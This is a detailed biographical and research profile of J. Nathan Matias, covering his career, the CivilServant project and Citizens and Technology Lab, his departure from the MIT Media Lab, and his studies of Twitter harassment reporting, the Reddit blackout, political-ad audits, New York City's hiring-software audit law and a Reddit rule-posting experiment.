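# J. Nathan Matias: career, research and public positions

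## Education, posts and the organizations he founded

J. Nathan Matias is a Guatemalan-American computer scientist and social scientist who studies how online platforms and AI systems affect the people who use them. He works at Cornell University, where he leads the Citizens and Technology Lab (CAT Lab), a public-interest research group that runs its studies together with online communities. *About J. Nathan Matias*, the biography on his site, lists him as an associate professor in the Department of Communication. He is also a field member in Information Science, which at Cornell means he can supervise graduate students in that subject although his post is in another department. His promotion seems recent, because the MIT Media Lab's *Three Media Lab researchers and alumni named 2026–27 Harvard Radcliffe Institute Fellows* lists him as an assistant professor. Neither page dates the change.

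Matias is spending the 2026–27 academic year in Boston as a fellow of Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, which offers yearlong fellowships across the sciences, humanities and arts. His project there is what he calls the science of civil liberties, which the MIT Media Lab describes as developing scientific methods and organizing communities to protect basic human freedoms in the digital era. He had already published an essay on the idea through CAT Lab in 2025. He also holds a post for the year at the Grefenstette Center for Ethics in Science, Technology, and the Law at Duquesne University. His biography calls this a fellowship too, but the center's *Staff and Partners* lists him as one of seven National Research Scholars, who work together during the year on research, teaching and writing about ethics, technology and faith.

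### Terms

Matias calls his approach citizen behavioral science. In these studies of human behavior, the affected community helps choose the question, run the study and use the result. In much citizen science, volunteers count birds or classify galaxies for professional scientists. In citizen behavioral science, the volunteers are also the people whose behavior is studied, so they have a stake in the answer and a reason to want a say in the method.

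The studies differ in how strong their evidence about causes is. In a field experiment, researchers assign a change at random in a real setting and compare what happens with and without it. For example, a forum might send a welcome message to a randomly chosen half of its newcomers. Because the choice was random, the message probably caused any later difference between the two halves that is larger than chance would produce. In an observational study, researchers record what happens without assigning anything, and have to infer causes. If the forums with the strictest rules are also the angriest, the rules may have angered members, or the forums may have adopted them because members were already angry.

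An audit is a systematic test, often run by outsiders, of what an automated system or a company's decision process does. The auditor might submit pairs of requests that differ in one detail and record which ones the system accepts. An audit can reveal a pattern of decisions without explaining how the company came to make them.

### Literature, hypertext and predictive text

The main dates of his career are these:

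| Years | Degree or post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | BA, English literature, with a computer science minor | Elizabethtown College |
| 2006–2008 | Second BA, English literature | University of Cambridge |
| 2010–2011 | Language solutions development | SwiftKey, London |
| 2011–2013 | Master's, media arts and sciences | MIT Media Lab |
| 2013 (summer) | PhD intern | Microsoft Fuse Labs |
| 2013–2017 | PhD, media arts and sciences | MIT Media Lab |
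| 2013–2017 | Fellow and affiliate | Berkman Klein Center, Harvard |
| 2015 (summer) | PhD intern | Microsoft Research Social Media Collective |
| 2017–2019 | Postdoctoral researcher | Princeton University |
| From 2019 | Assistant, later associate professor | Cornell University |
| 2022–2023 | Fellow | Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, Stanford |
| 2022 and 2023 (summers) | Visiting associate research scholar | Knight First Amendment Institute, Columbia |
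| 2026–2027 | Fellow | Radcliffe Institute, Harvard |

In a CV from his Princeton years, Matias gives 2006 to 2008 for both of his undergraduate degrees. Those dates cannot be right for Elizabethtown, because in the same CV he lists scholarships there between 2002 and 2005 and his senior dissertation in 2005.

That dissertation, *Philadelphia Fullerine*, was also an interactive installation. His paper about it won the 2005 Nelson Award for the best newcomer paper in hypertext research, the study of linked documents that a reader moves through by choice. He then went to Cambridge on a Davies Jackson Scholarship, which pays for American graduates to take a second BA at St John's College. He wrote one dissertation there on the African novelists Sol Plaatje and Chinua Achebe and another on moral choice in interactive fiction, stories whose course depends on the reader's decisions. Cambridge also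 gave him an MA, which it confers on its own BAs after some years without requiring further study, though some biographies list it as a separate degree.

He stayed in Britain and went into startups. According to the Berkman Center, he was on the Texperts team that expanded "microwork", in which large jobs are split into small tasks for many remote workers, to customers and workers on four continents. He also became founding chief technical adviser of the Ministry of Stories, a creative writing center in London. In 2010 and 2011, he worked at SwiftKey, a London company whose phone keyboard predicted the next word, where he helped extend the prediction systems to more of the world. Microsoft bought SwiftKey in 2016, five years after he left.

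### MIT, Harvard and two summers at Microsoft

Matias entered the MIT Media Lab in 2011 and joined its Center for Civic Media, which studied how people use media for social change. The center's director, Ethan Zuckerman, supervised both of his graduate degrees. His 2013 master's thesis, *Networked Tactics for Gender Representation in the Media*, was about how to get more women into the news, and the Knight Foundation gave $30,000 for a related tool, Open Gender Tracker. During his doctorate he was a fellow and then an affiliate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, where he and Brian Keegan, a computational social scientist, ran a seminar on cooperation.

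Matias held two summer internships for PhD students at Microsoft but never a staff post. The first, in 2013, was at Fuse Labs, a Microsoft group that built experimental social software. He worked there on tools that let neighbors report local news together, and in 2014 he published one of them, NewsPad, with the researcher Andrés Monroy-Hernández. He later published a study with Monroy-Hernández and Emma Spiro of systems that let colleagues thank each other at work. He remained interested in thanks and studied it again in experiments with Wikipedia.

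The second internship, in 2015, is more relevant to his current work. The Social Media Collective was a group of social scientists at Microsoft Research in New England who studied social media as part of culture and working life, often through interviews and long observation. Kate Crawford, Mary Gray and Tarleton Gillespie all worked with the group, and each served on one of his MIT committees: Crawford for his 2013 master's thesis, Gray for the general examination that precedes a dissertation, and Gillespie for the dissertation. He therefore knew some of this circle before the internship began. At the end of the summer of 2015, he gave a talk at Microsoft Research on the volunteer moderators who set and enforce the rules of Reddit's topic forums, called subreddits. These moderators became the subject of his dissertation research.

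He had a good deal of other contact with the industry in these years. Jigsaw, a Google unit, paid for a workshop on online harassment research that he organized at MIT in 2016, and he lectured at Facebook and Twitter in the fall of 2017. Matias now states on his site that he maintains independence from the technology industry "to protect the integrity of my public voice". This is consistent with his student years only if it refers to his present work.

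### The argument of the dissertation

Matias lists his dissertation as *Governing Humans and Machines in an Experimenting Society*, while MIT's library lists it as *Governing human and machine behavior in an experimenting society*. In it, Matias (2017) observes that people now depend on technologies that record their behavior and coordinate what they do with billions of others. He argues that whoever can watch and intervene in people's lives on that scale can govern them, and asks how to govern wisely and who should be responsible. He concludes that governing wisely requires large-scale social experiments, remade to follow democratic values.

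The title comes from "The Experimenting Society", an essay by Donald Campbell, an American psychologist and theorist of policy evaluation. According to AcaWiki's summary, Campbell asked whether an open society can also be an experimenting one. A government that tests its policies by experiment learns which ones work, but it also treats citizens as subjects and gives influence to the experts who design the tests and interpret the results. In a talk for MIT Comparative Media Studies, Matias traced this worry to debates between the 1940s and the 1970s about authoritarian uses of statistics. He drew on Campbell, the psychologist Kurt Lewin and the philosopher Karl Popper for a democratic alternative.

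Matias thinks platforms have revived the old dispute. In the same talk, he said that they run hundreds of undisclosed experiments a day on pricing and advertising, while the algorithms that shape social life stay opaque to the public. He called this "corporate libertarian paternalism". He wants more experiments, with the affected people in charge of them.

Matias first used qualitative and quantitative methods to study how hundreds of Reddit communities already governed themselves. He then designed CivilServant, software that communities could use to test their own responses to harassment and misinformation. Finally, he examined whether communities debated the results and used them to set policy. The claim that this research is democratic depends largely on that last step, because an experiment debated only by the research team is still a form of rule by experts.

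Matias argues that if software makes social experiments cheap, many communities can run them, repeat each other's studies and find out where a result holds and where it fails. He disputes the common view that such experiments are rare, expensive and add to the power of experts. In *Gathering the Custodians of the Internet*, CivilServant reasoned that a single study never settles a complex social problem, because the problem varies from place to place, and that many studies would be needed for the research to be useful.

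The argument is weak in its use of the word "community", because members do not usually elect Reddit's moderators. A study that moderators request and approve is closer to the people concerned than one ordered by a company's product team, and moderators have to answer to members who can complain or leave. Still, a member may have no more say over being in the experiment than a customer has over a company's price test. Public debate of the results only partly makes up for this.

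### CivilServant

CivilServant began as software and later became an organization. In *CivilServant Software*, Matias (2017) says he first developed it as part of his PhD, with Merry Mou, then a master's student in computer science at MIT. He describes it as infrastructure that lets online communities do behavioral research independently of the tech industry. By the time he finished his doctorate, large Reddit communities had used it to test ways of reducing harassment and of keeping the site's algorithms from promoting unreliable news.

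In May 2017 Matias announced that Global Voices would incubate CivilServant, his dissertation project. Global Voices is an international organization of bloggers, journalists and activists that he had admired since 2009. From that summer it gave CivilServant advice and administrative support as the project became a research nonprofit. In the near term, Matias wanted to raise enough money to complete the first fifty studies. Over the next few years he wanted to extend the software beyond Reddit, work with communities in more countries and build a process for ethics and accountability.

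The early money came mostly from foundations, including $140,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2017 and $20,000 from Mozilla. In January 2018 CivilServant held its first summit at MIT, where 55 community representatives and researchers worked out directions for research. The organizers had set aside a whole day for moderators to plan studies. *Moderators*, CivilServant's invitation to the event, listed proposed topics that included alternatives to permanent bans, the effect of downvotes on conflict and the human impact of moderation by machine learning. These are practical problems for someone who runs a forum, and they give a fair idea of what Matias meant by letting communities choose the question.

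He ran all this from Princeton, where he was a postdoctoral researcher from 2017 to 2019. Princeton CITP's *J. Nathan Matias* places him at the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, the sociology department and Elizabeth Levy Paluck's psychology laboratory. Paluck was the third member of his dissertation committee, with Zuckerman and Gillespie, and she joined CivilServant as a researcher and adviser. She studies how people come to follow or defy social norms, using field experiments on subjects such as bullying in schools. In the spring of 2018 Matias taught a Princeton seminar, Designing Field Experiments at Scale, on the practice, ethics and politics of large experiments that many groups repeat.

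Cornell hired him as an assistant professor in 2019, and CivilServant moved with him. Its *About us* page, written during the move, describes it as still a nonprofit under Global Voices, "in transition out of MIT into Cornell University", with a research manager, two data specialists and a public engagement strategist. University ethics boards approved its procedures. Its software had made experiments cheaper, but a subreddit that wanted one still had to write to Matias or his staff. The team hoped that any community would one day be able to open an account and set up its own experiment.

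The new name, Citizens and Technology Lab, followed soon after. Matias was publishing under it by 2020, and the Social Science Research Council's *Nathan Matias* identifies the lab as "formerly CivilServant". The lab also widened its scope beyond Reddit to communities on Wikipedia and Twitter, and added what Matias calls behavioral consumer protection research, on how digital products affect their users. It posts the results of all its experiments on its own site, according to the Citizens and Technology Lab's *Our Purpose*. The MacArthur Foundation's *Cornell University College of Agriculture and Life Sciences* records a grant to the lab of $900,000 over three years from 2022, more than six times the largest of CivilServant's grants in 2017. The summits have continued internationally and are one way the lab finds questions to study.

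### The break with the Media Lab

While at Princeton, Matias was still a visiting scholar at the Center for Civic Media, which also hosted CivilServant's data architect. He ended the affiliation in August 2019. In *Leaving the MIT Media Lab*, Matias (2019) wrote that on August 15 he first heard of the business relationship between Joi Ito, the lab's director, and the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and of Epstein's ties to the lab. The lab's dealings with Epstein came after he pleaded guilty in 2008 to prostitution-related charges involving underage girls. Epstein died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex trafficking charges.

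Matias said that he researches ways to protect women and other vulnerable people from online abuse and harassment, and that he could not do this "with integrity" from a place with such a relationship to Jeffrey Epstein. Zuckerman had announced his own departure the day before. CBS News' *MIT Media Lab researchers quit over hub's ties to Jeffrey Epstein* reports that Ito had asked Zuckerman to meet Epstein in 2014, and that Zuckerman refused and urged Ito to stay away from Epstein too.

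Zuckerman had no other job to go to and planned to stay until the following May for the sake of his students. Matias was already on the Cornell faculty, and in a post quoted in The Tech's *Two academics to leave Media Lab over Epstein ties*, he said he had a "good home" for his MIT research. He offered to help Zuckerman's students and staff through the change. VentureBeat's *Amid Epstein fallout, MIT's Center for Civic Media director resigns* also quotes his hope that the lab could use a terrible situation to become a better place.

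The known total of Epstein's donations grew within days. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, had reported a $50,000 donation to MIT in 2012, and the Boston Globe found public records of at least $200,000. On August 22, the day after Matias's statement, MIT's president, Rafael Reif, apologized for accepting about $800,000 from Epstein for the Media Lab and individual researchers. Ito had already apologized and promised to raise an equal amount for groups that support survivors of trafficking. Physics World's *MIT Media Lab boss quits over Jeffrey Epstein links* recounts that he resigned in September, after The New Yorker reported that the lab's connections with Epstein went much deeper. Zuckerman went on to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. The Media Lab now lists both men as past members on its page for CivilServant, and in 2026 it announced Matias's Radcliffe fellowship among its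 alumni's successes.

### Cornell and the visiting posts

Matias says the classes he teaches at Cornell each year reach almost a tenth of the university's students. In some of these classes, students do technology research with nonprofits, and Cornell gave him its George D. Levy Engaged Teaching and Research Award for that work in 2024.

He spent the 2022–23 academic year at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), which hosts scholars for a year of research away from their own universities. He was the Lenore Annenberg and Wallis Annenberg Fellow in Communication and a Siegel Research Fellow, according to the Siegel Family Endowment's *Nathan Matias*. CASBS's *Jorge Nathan Matias* lists publications from the fellowship, including a 2023 essay in *Nature* whose title states its thesis, "Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together". An algorithm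 that ranks posts responds to what people click, and people click on what it ranks highly, so studying either one alone can miss behavior they produce together.

Matias spent the summers before and after that year at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which works on freedom of speech through research, lawsuits and public education. According to the institute's announcement (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2022), he was to spend the first summer helping to organize the new Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which he had co-founded, and writing a paper on why diversity matters in research that is independent of industry. In 2023 he was to draw up a multi-year research agenda on human-algorithm behavior, freedom of expression and reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring. His stated aim was to develop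 a science of human-algorithm behavior in keeping with the spirit of the First Amendment. This was an early form of the civil-liberties project he has now taken to Radcliffe.

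## Studies of platforms and hiring software from the outside

Matias has never had inside access to most of the systems he studies. In the five studies below, he and his co-authors used evidence from outside: harassment reports sent to an advocacy group, a protest on Reddit, conversations with moderators, test advertisements and employers' websites. They did the fieldwork between 2014 and 2023, and most of the companies' rules have changed since.

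### Harassment reports to Twitter

In November 2014 Twitter gave "authorized reporter" status to Women, Action, and the Media (WAM!), a North American nonprofit that campaigns for gender justice in the media. WAM! could report harassment on other people's behalf, and Twitter would give its reports special attention. WAM! collected reports through its own website for three weeks, then invited researchers to analyze them. Matias did so with the anthropologist Amy Johnson, Whitney Erin Boesel, Brian Keegan, Charlie DeTar and WAM!'s founder, Jaclyn Friedman. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) covers who reported harassment, what they reported and how often Twitter acted. The academics worked unpaid and outside their universities.

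WAM!'s reviewers first judged whether a report was genuine and often wrote back for details. If they thought Twitter should act, they submitted the case through Twitter's standard abuse form, and Twitter's staff decided what to do. Volunteers later read all 185 of Twitter's messages and matched its decisions to the original reports.

WAM! received 811 submissions, many of them spam or duplicates, and judged 317 genuine. In 57% of these, the sender was reporting on someone else's behalf, and in 67% the sender claimed to have told Twitter already. WAM! opened 161 tickets with Twitter, which acted on 55% of them, suspending 70 accounts, warning 18 and deleting one.

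Twitter acted least often on doxxing, the publication of someone's private information. It acted in 7 doxxing cases and declined 13, compared with 16 and 5 for threats of violence. In a statistical model that controlled for whether WAM! had recorded an assessment of the safety risk, the odds of action on doxxing were about a third of those for threats. WAM!'s reviewers attributed the difference to Twitter's evidence rules, not to less concern about doxxing. Twitter required a link to the offending post and rejected screenshots, but harassers often posted an address and deleted it soon afterwards.

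WAM! asked for reports of gender-based harassment, took them in English and passed on only the cases it believed in, so the 55% is not the rate an ordinary user could have expected. Nobody sent the same cases through Twitter's normal channel for comparison, so the study cannot show whether WAM!'s special status helped. Matias and colleagues also looked for favoritism toward popular or long-standing accounts and found none. This test was weak because they looked up follower counts in late December, when the accounts Twitter had permanently suspended were no longer visible, and because one of the models had only 61 cases.

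The rates describe Twitter in late 2014. Twitter changed its reporting tools several times within months of the project, and Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and later renamed it X.

### The Reddit blackout

Matias was studying Reddit's moderators during his second Microsoft internship when many of them went on strike. In July 2015, after Reddit dismissed an employee, moderators of 2,278 subreddits closed their forums to readers and demanded better communication and tools. His early analysis, *Moderator Solidarity on Reddit* (2015), found that six of the ten largest subreddits joined, along with 29% of the top 100 and 5% of the top 20,000.

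In *Going Dark* (2016), which he wrote alone, Matias asked why some communities joined the protest and others did not. He collected data on 52,735 subreddits with at least one comment in the month before the protest. He also read public statements by more than 200 subreddits that joined and discussions in those that declined, and he interviewed 13 moderators for 90 minutes each. He then posted ideas for statistical tests in public Reddit threads and revised them with moderators until they agreed the analysis was fair. He called this participatory hypothesis testing.

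Scholars of social movements disagree about whether people protest mainly because they have grievances or because they have the means to organize. Matias found support for both views. In *How Do Users Take Collective Action Against Online Platforms* (2016), a summary of his results published by the Social Media Collective, he wrote that subreddits were more likely to join the protest if they had more moderators or if their moderation work was heavier and riskier. Moderators who were active in forums about Reddit itself were also more likely to take part. Subreddits were less likely to join if they were isolated or if their moderators took a large part in their own forum's conversations.

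These results are associations. Matias warned in the early analysis that by "predict" he meant statistical inference, since he could not have forecast who would join. Moderators may have heard the case for a strike in the forums about Reddit, or people who already cared how the company was run may have been drawn to both the forums and the strike. The results also depended on the model. In August 2015 Matias found that the number of moderators barely mattered and advised readers not to make much of it, but in the final paper it was an important factor. Asking moderators to approve the model guards against an outsider misreading them, but it may also favor the explanations moderators like to give for their own actions.

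Matias wrote in 2016 that the protest had succeeded, because the company agreed to negotiate. Later events make that success look less secure. Moderators staged another large blackout in 2023, over Reddit's charges for access to its data. Reddit then began requiring moderators of most communities to ask permission before making a public forum private, as eMarketer's *Reddit takes steps to avoid user blackouts, protecting ad space* (2024) explains. Only communities that are new or have fewer than 5,000 members are exempt, so the large forums that made the 2015 protest effective can no longer close without permission. *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* (2025), a study of a 2023 strike on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, notes that concessions won by such protests have often been temporary.

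The research has become harder to repeat. Matias took much of his data from Reddit's free public interface, and a researcher writing in GroupLens' *The Reddit Blackout* found that the new charges had made subreddit data harder to get. Comparison is still possible, since Schmitz and Samory (2025) analyzed participation in both blackouts in *From Volunteerism to Corporatization*.

### Whom moderators answer to

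Matias used the Reddit research to make a broader argument about what moderation is. He presented a first version at an Oxford conference in 2016 and, again as sole author, published *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online* in 2019. The article draws on a sample from the same population of more than 52,000 subreddits and on over a dozen interviews.

Earlier scholars had mostly described moderation as unpaid labor for a company, civic participation in a community, or rule by a small group of insiders. Matias argues that moderators have to answer to the company, their community and other moderators all at once. In the conference paper *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (2016), he adds that they negotiate how each of these groups sees them, especially at moments of tension. During the blackout, for example, a moderator who closed a forum was standing with other moderators against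 the company, but also had to justify the closure to members who could no longer use it.

This helps to explain why better pay or better software would not settle every dispute about moderation. But a dozen or so interviews can show only that these pressures exist and how moderators talk about them, not how common each pressure is or which is usually strongest. Moderators who agreed to long interviews around the time of a protest were probably more engaged than most, and all of them worked on one site.

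*All That's Happening Behind the Scenes*, a later study by other researchers, used private logs kept by moderators to estimate that Reddit's moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At the median US wage for comparable services, the company would have had to pay $3.4 million for that year's work. The estimate doesn't include what the work was worth to members.

### Test advertisements on Google and Facebook

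After Russian operators bought American political ads in 2016, Google and Facebook began to require election advertisers to prove their identity. Facebook also applied the rule to ads about "issues of national importance", a category that US regulators had found too hard to define. In 2018 news outlets reported that Facebook was blocking ads with no connection to an election, including one for Bush's Beans, which shares its name with two presidents. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) describes a kind of experiment designed to measure how often this happened. Austin Hounsel was then at Princeton and Nick Feamster at the University of Chicago.

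They ran the test as follows:

1. With advice from election lawyers, they chose three kinds of harmless ad that a reviewer might mistake for a political one. These were for music albums by artists who shared a candidate's surname, for national parks, and for Veterans Day parades.
2. Their software collected candidates' names, albums, parks and parades from public databases and websites, and filled in templates. One template urged people to visit a park "before it's destroyed by climate change!"
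3. The software simulated thousands of possible audits to work out how many ads they needed. They settled on about 20 for each of 24 combinations of platform, tester's location, type of election, political leaning and type of ad.
4. The software divided the ads among seven testers, all US citizens. Some placed ads from the United States in dollars and others from abroad in foreign currency.
5. The testers posted the ads by hand, because automatic posting might have triggered rules against inauthentic accounts. They offered one unit of currency a day for each ad over 48 hours, and recorded whether the platform published it.

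The researchers counted a refusal as wrongful only when the platform cited its election policy. When Facebook blocked an album cover for showing too much skin, for example, they changed the picture, resubmitted the ad and left the refusal out of the count. They appealed two of the refusals, and Facebook reversed both.

Between September 17 and October 10, 2018, the testers placed 477 ads. Google refused none of its 239. Facebook refused 10 of 238, or 4.2%:

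| Ads placed on Facebook | Number | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| National parks | 40 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Veterans Day parades | 41 | 2 | 4.9% |
| Music albums | 157 | 1 | 0.6% |

The difference between albums and the other two types was larger than chance would readily produce (p = 0.005). The overall 4.2% means less, because it depends on the mix of ads the researchers chose. With more park ads and fewer albums, they would have reported a higher rate.

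The word "wrongful" is also debatable. A reviewer told to look for issues of national importance could reasonably have objected to the mention of climate change. The two successful appeals suggest that Facebook did not read its policy that way, but the team did not appeal the other eight refusals. The study also provided little evidence about political bias. Facebook refused seven ads that might pass for left-leaning and three that might pass for right-leaning, a difference that chance could explain. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because nearly all the refused ads were for parks, which always counted as left-leaning, or parades, which always counted as right-leaning.

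Matias and colleagues did not post real campaign ads, partly because US law bars nonprofit universities from electioneering. They could therefore count harmless ads that the platforms refused, but not political ads that the platforms wrongly accepted. Google refused none of the harmless ads, which may mean that it judged them accurately or that it hardly enforced its policy.

In 2019 Facebook changed its rules to accommodate government advertising. The researchers said they could not confirm that their work had played any part.

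### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law was meant to let job seekers check whether a company's software was likely to be biased against them, so that their choices would push employers toward fairer products.

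The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

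*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined whether employers were publishing what the law required. Matias was the last author, and the team included Briana Vecchione and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students in a Cornell lecture course acted as job seekers for extra credit, without applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and saved anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers checked what the students had saved, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

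The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students described the search as difficult and frustrating. Fewer than a third of the documents they took for audit reports were audit reports.

The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other evidence. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test, so two companies can use the same product and only one has to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

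A missing document might therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, or has decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. The employer may have sent its notices to applicants by email or post, as the law allows. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, hiding a bad result, or posting its documents where nobody can find them. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but could not calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many the law covered.

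Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have good reason to withhold a poor result, because it could be used against them in a federal discrimination case that would cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If employers publish mainly good results, the public record makes hiring software look fairer than it is.

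The sample leans toward professional jobs, and the students searched only four months after the law took effect, so compliance may since have improved. Enforcement was still weak two years later. New York State's comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and in December 2025 reported that enforcement was "ineffective" (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies (AI Audits USA, *Local Law 144 Statistics*). The department promised to be more proactive, but in April 2026 RiskTemplate, which advises companies on compliance, still described a crackdown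 as yet to come.

### What observation and audit can each establish

Observation can reveal problems that researchers did not know to look for. In 2014, WAM!'s reviewers kept encountering Twitter harassers who posted an address and then deleted it, a tactic that someone designing a test might not have thought of. Observation also deals with real cases, sometimes in very large numbers. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues studied Facebook's political ad rules with data on 33.8 million ads, about 140,000 times as many as Matias and his colleagues placed there.

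Records in these studies are often missing because of the behavior being studied, a weakness that a larger sample does not solve. Twitter's suspensions removed the accounts whose follower counts Matias needed, and employers with bad audit results have the most reason to withhold them.

In 2018 the platforms' public archives contained only ads that the companies had labeled as political, so nobody could use them to count the harmless ads the companies had refused. Matias and colleagues point out that even a complete archive could mislead, because if one candidate's staff were worse at advertising, their ads might fail more often without any bias by the platform. An audit avoids these problems because the researchers create the cases and see every outcome. The researchers sent similar ads to both companies, so they could attribute a difference in refusals to the companies' decisions. But they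 learned only about the ads they wrote, over three and a half weeks.

In New York's bias audits, auditors generally calculate the ratios from records of past applicants, without running an experiment, so a low ratio may reflect differences between the applicants, a fault in the software, or both. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves much of the method open, including how the auditor gets access to the system and what evidence to collect. To find out whether a tool treats equally qualified people differently, an auditor would have to submit matched applications, much as Matias's testers submitted ads.

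## Field experiments run with online communities

Matias built CivilServant so that moderators could test their own ideas by experiment, and communities on Reddit and Wikipedia have done so. Observation and audits can reveal problems on a platform but rarely show moderators what to do about them.

### How a CivilServant experiment works

The Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025) takes as its example a forum that wants to know whether posting its rules at the top of a discussion reduces the number of comments that moderators have to remove. The experiment would go like this:

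1. Moderators and researchers agree on the question, the change to test and the outcome to measure. The researchers enter the settings in a text file.
2. The moderators give the software's account, CivilServantBot, the permissions it needs on their forum. The platform does not have to approve the study.
3. The software checks the forum at regular intervals and saves what people post and what moderators remove.
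4. When someone starts a discussion, the software decides at random whether it will carry the rules. It does this in small batches with a fixed number of each kind, so that a busy day cannot end up mostly on one side.
5. The software posts the rules in the chosen discussions and leaves the others alone.
6. The researchers compare the two groups and report to the community, which debates the result and decides whether to change its policy.

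In an earlier paper, also called *CivilServant*, Matias and Mou (2018) studied the last step of two Reddit experiments, in which they presented the results in public threads. They found that moderators had used the evidence in their daily practice and in community policy, and that other communities and platforms had repeated the experiments. These findings are encouraging, but they rest on two cases, and the researchers were judging the usefulness of their own software.

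The first experiments grew out of Matias's contacts with a few large forums. At the January 2018 summit at MIT, his team sought research questions from more communities. About 25 of the roughly 55 people in the private workshop were moderators, who together helped run 60 of the largest communities on the internet. They and the researchers came up with 22 kinds of studies, according to CivilServant. Some were about moderators, such as how to limit the trauma of reading abusive material. Others were about how to support people who attract organized harassment after speaking about sexual assault, how to treat well-meaning newcomers who break a rule, and how moderation by AI affects behavior.

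Matias then rated each proposal for its value to the community, wider social impact and contribution to science, while his team worked out what new software it would need. He planned to use the ratings to direct the year's work and fundraising. Moderators influenced the agenda, but the researchers decided what to do first.

### Posting the rules on Reddit's science forum

In 2016 Reddit's r/science forum had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who removed roughly half of all comments by newcomers. The moderators wanted to know whether displaying the rules would help. Research on social norms suggested that people would behave better if they knew what the group accepted. But the rules might put newcomers off by making commenting look like more work or by making them feel unwelcome.

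For 29 days from August 25, CivilServant posted a short message at the top of randomly chosen discussions. It said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and that 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* prints the message but wrongly implies that all 2,190 discussions in the study carried it. Many had no message and served as the comparison.

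The moderators changed their forum's code so that they could not tell which discussions had the message. This mattered because the main outcome was their own decision to keep or remove a comment. A moderator who hoped the rules would work might otherwise have been more lenient in discussions that displayed them.

Matias published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. His summary, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2016, updated 2019), covers 62,457 comments, of which newcomers wrote 18,264. Without a message posting the rules, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with them. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

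The message improved the average comment but probably gave moderators more to remove, because newcomers commented more. If newcomers would have written 100 comments without the message, moderators would have removed about 48. With the message, newcomers would have written about 170, and moderators would have removed about 67, even at the lower removal rate.

In an earlier statistical report on nearly the same data, Matias (2016) estimated that the message raised compliance by 7.3 percentage points. The standard error in that report implies that the message multiplied the odds of a newcomer's comment surviving by between 1.1 and 2.1, so it very probably helped, but the effect could be small or large. The effect on the number of comments is less certain because most discussions attracted no newcomers and a few attracted many. His estimate of that effect for ordinary discussions was 59% in 2016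 and 70% in the final paper.

The 2016 report also includes a result that ran the other way. Besides ordinary discussions of journal articles, the forum held question-and-answer sessions with scientists, and the experiment covered 24 of them:

| Effect of posting a message | Ordinary discussions (2,190) | Question-and-answer sessions (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer comments | +59% | −65.5% |
| All comments | +57.1% | −54.1% |
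| Comments removed by moderators | +36.1% | −28.6% |

Matias had not expected newcomer comments to drop in the question-and-answer sessions, and he did not plan the comparison in advance. With only 24 sessions, the drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 10% to 86%. The sessions also carried a different message, which was longer, included other instructions and invited academics to display their credentials. That message may have discouraged newcomers, or people may respond differently to rules in a question-and-answer session. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The final paper's 2,190 discussions exclude the 24 sessions, so its main result applies only to ordinary discussions.

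The paper's title refers to preventing harassment, but Matias counted every comment that moderators removed, including jokes and memes. Harassment may therefore have fallen by more or less than the total suggests. He also points out that the software could observe only people who commented. The message may have persuaded some people to behave better, or attracted better-behaved people who would otherwise have stayed silent.

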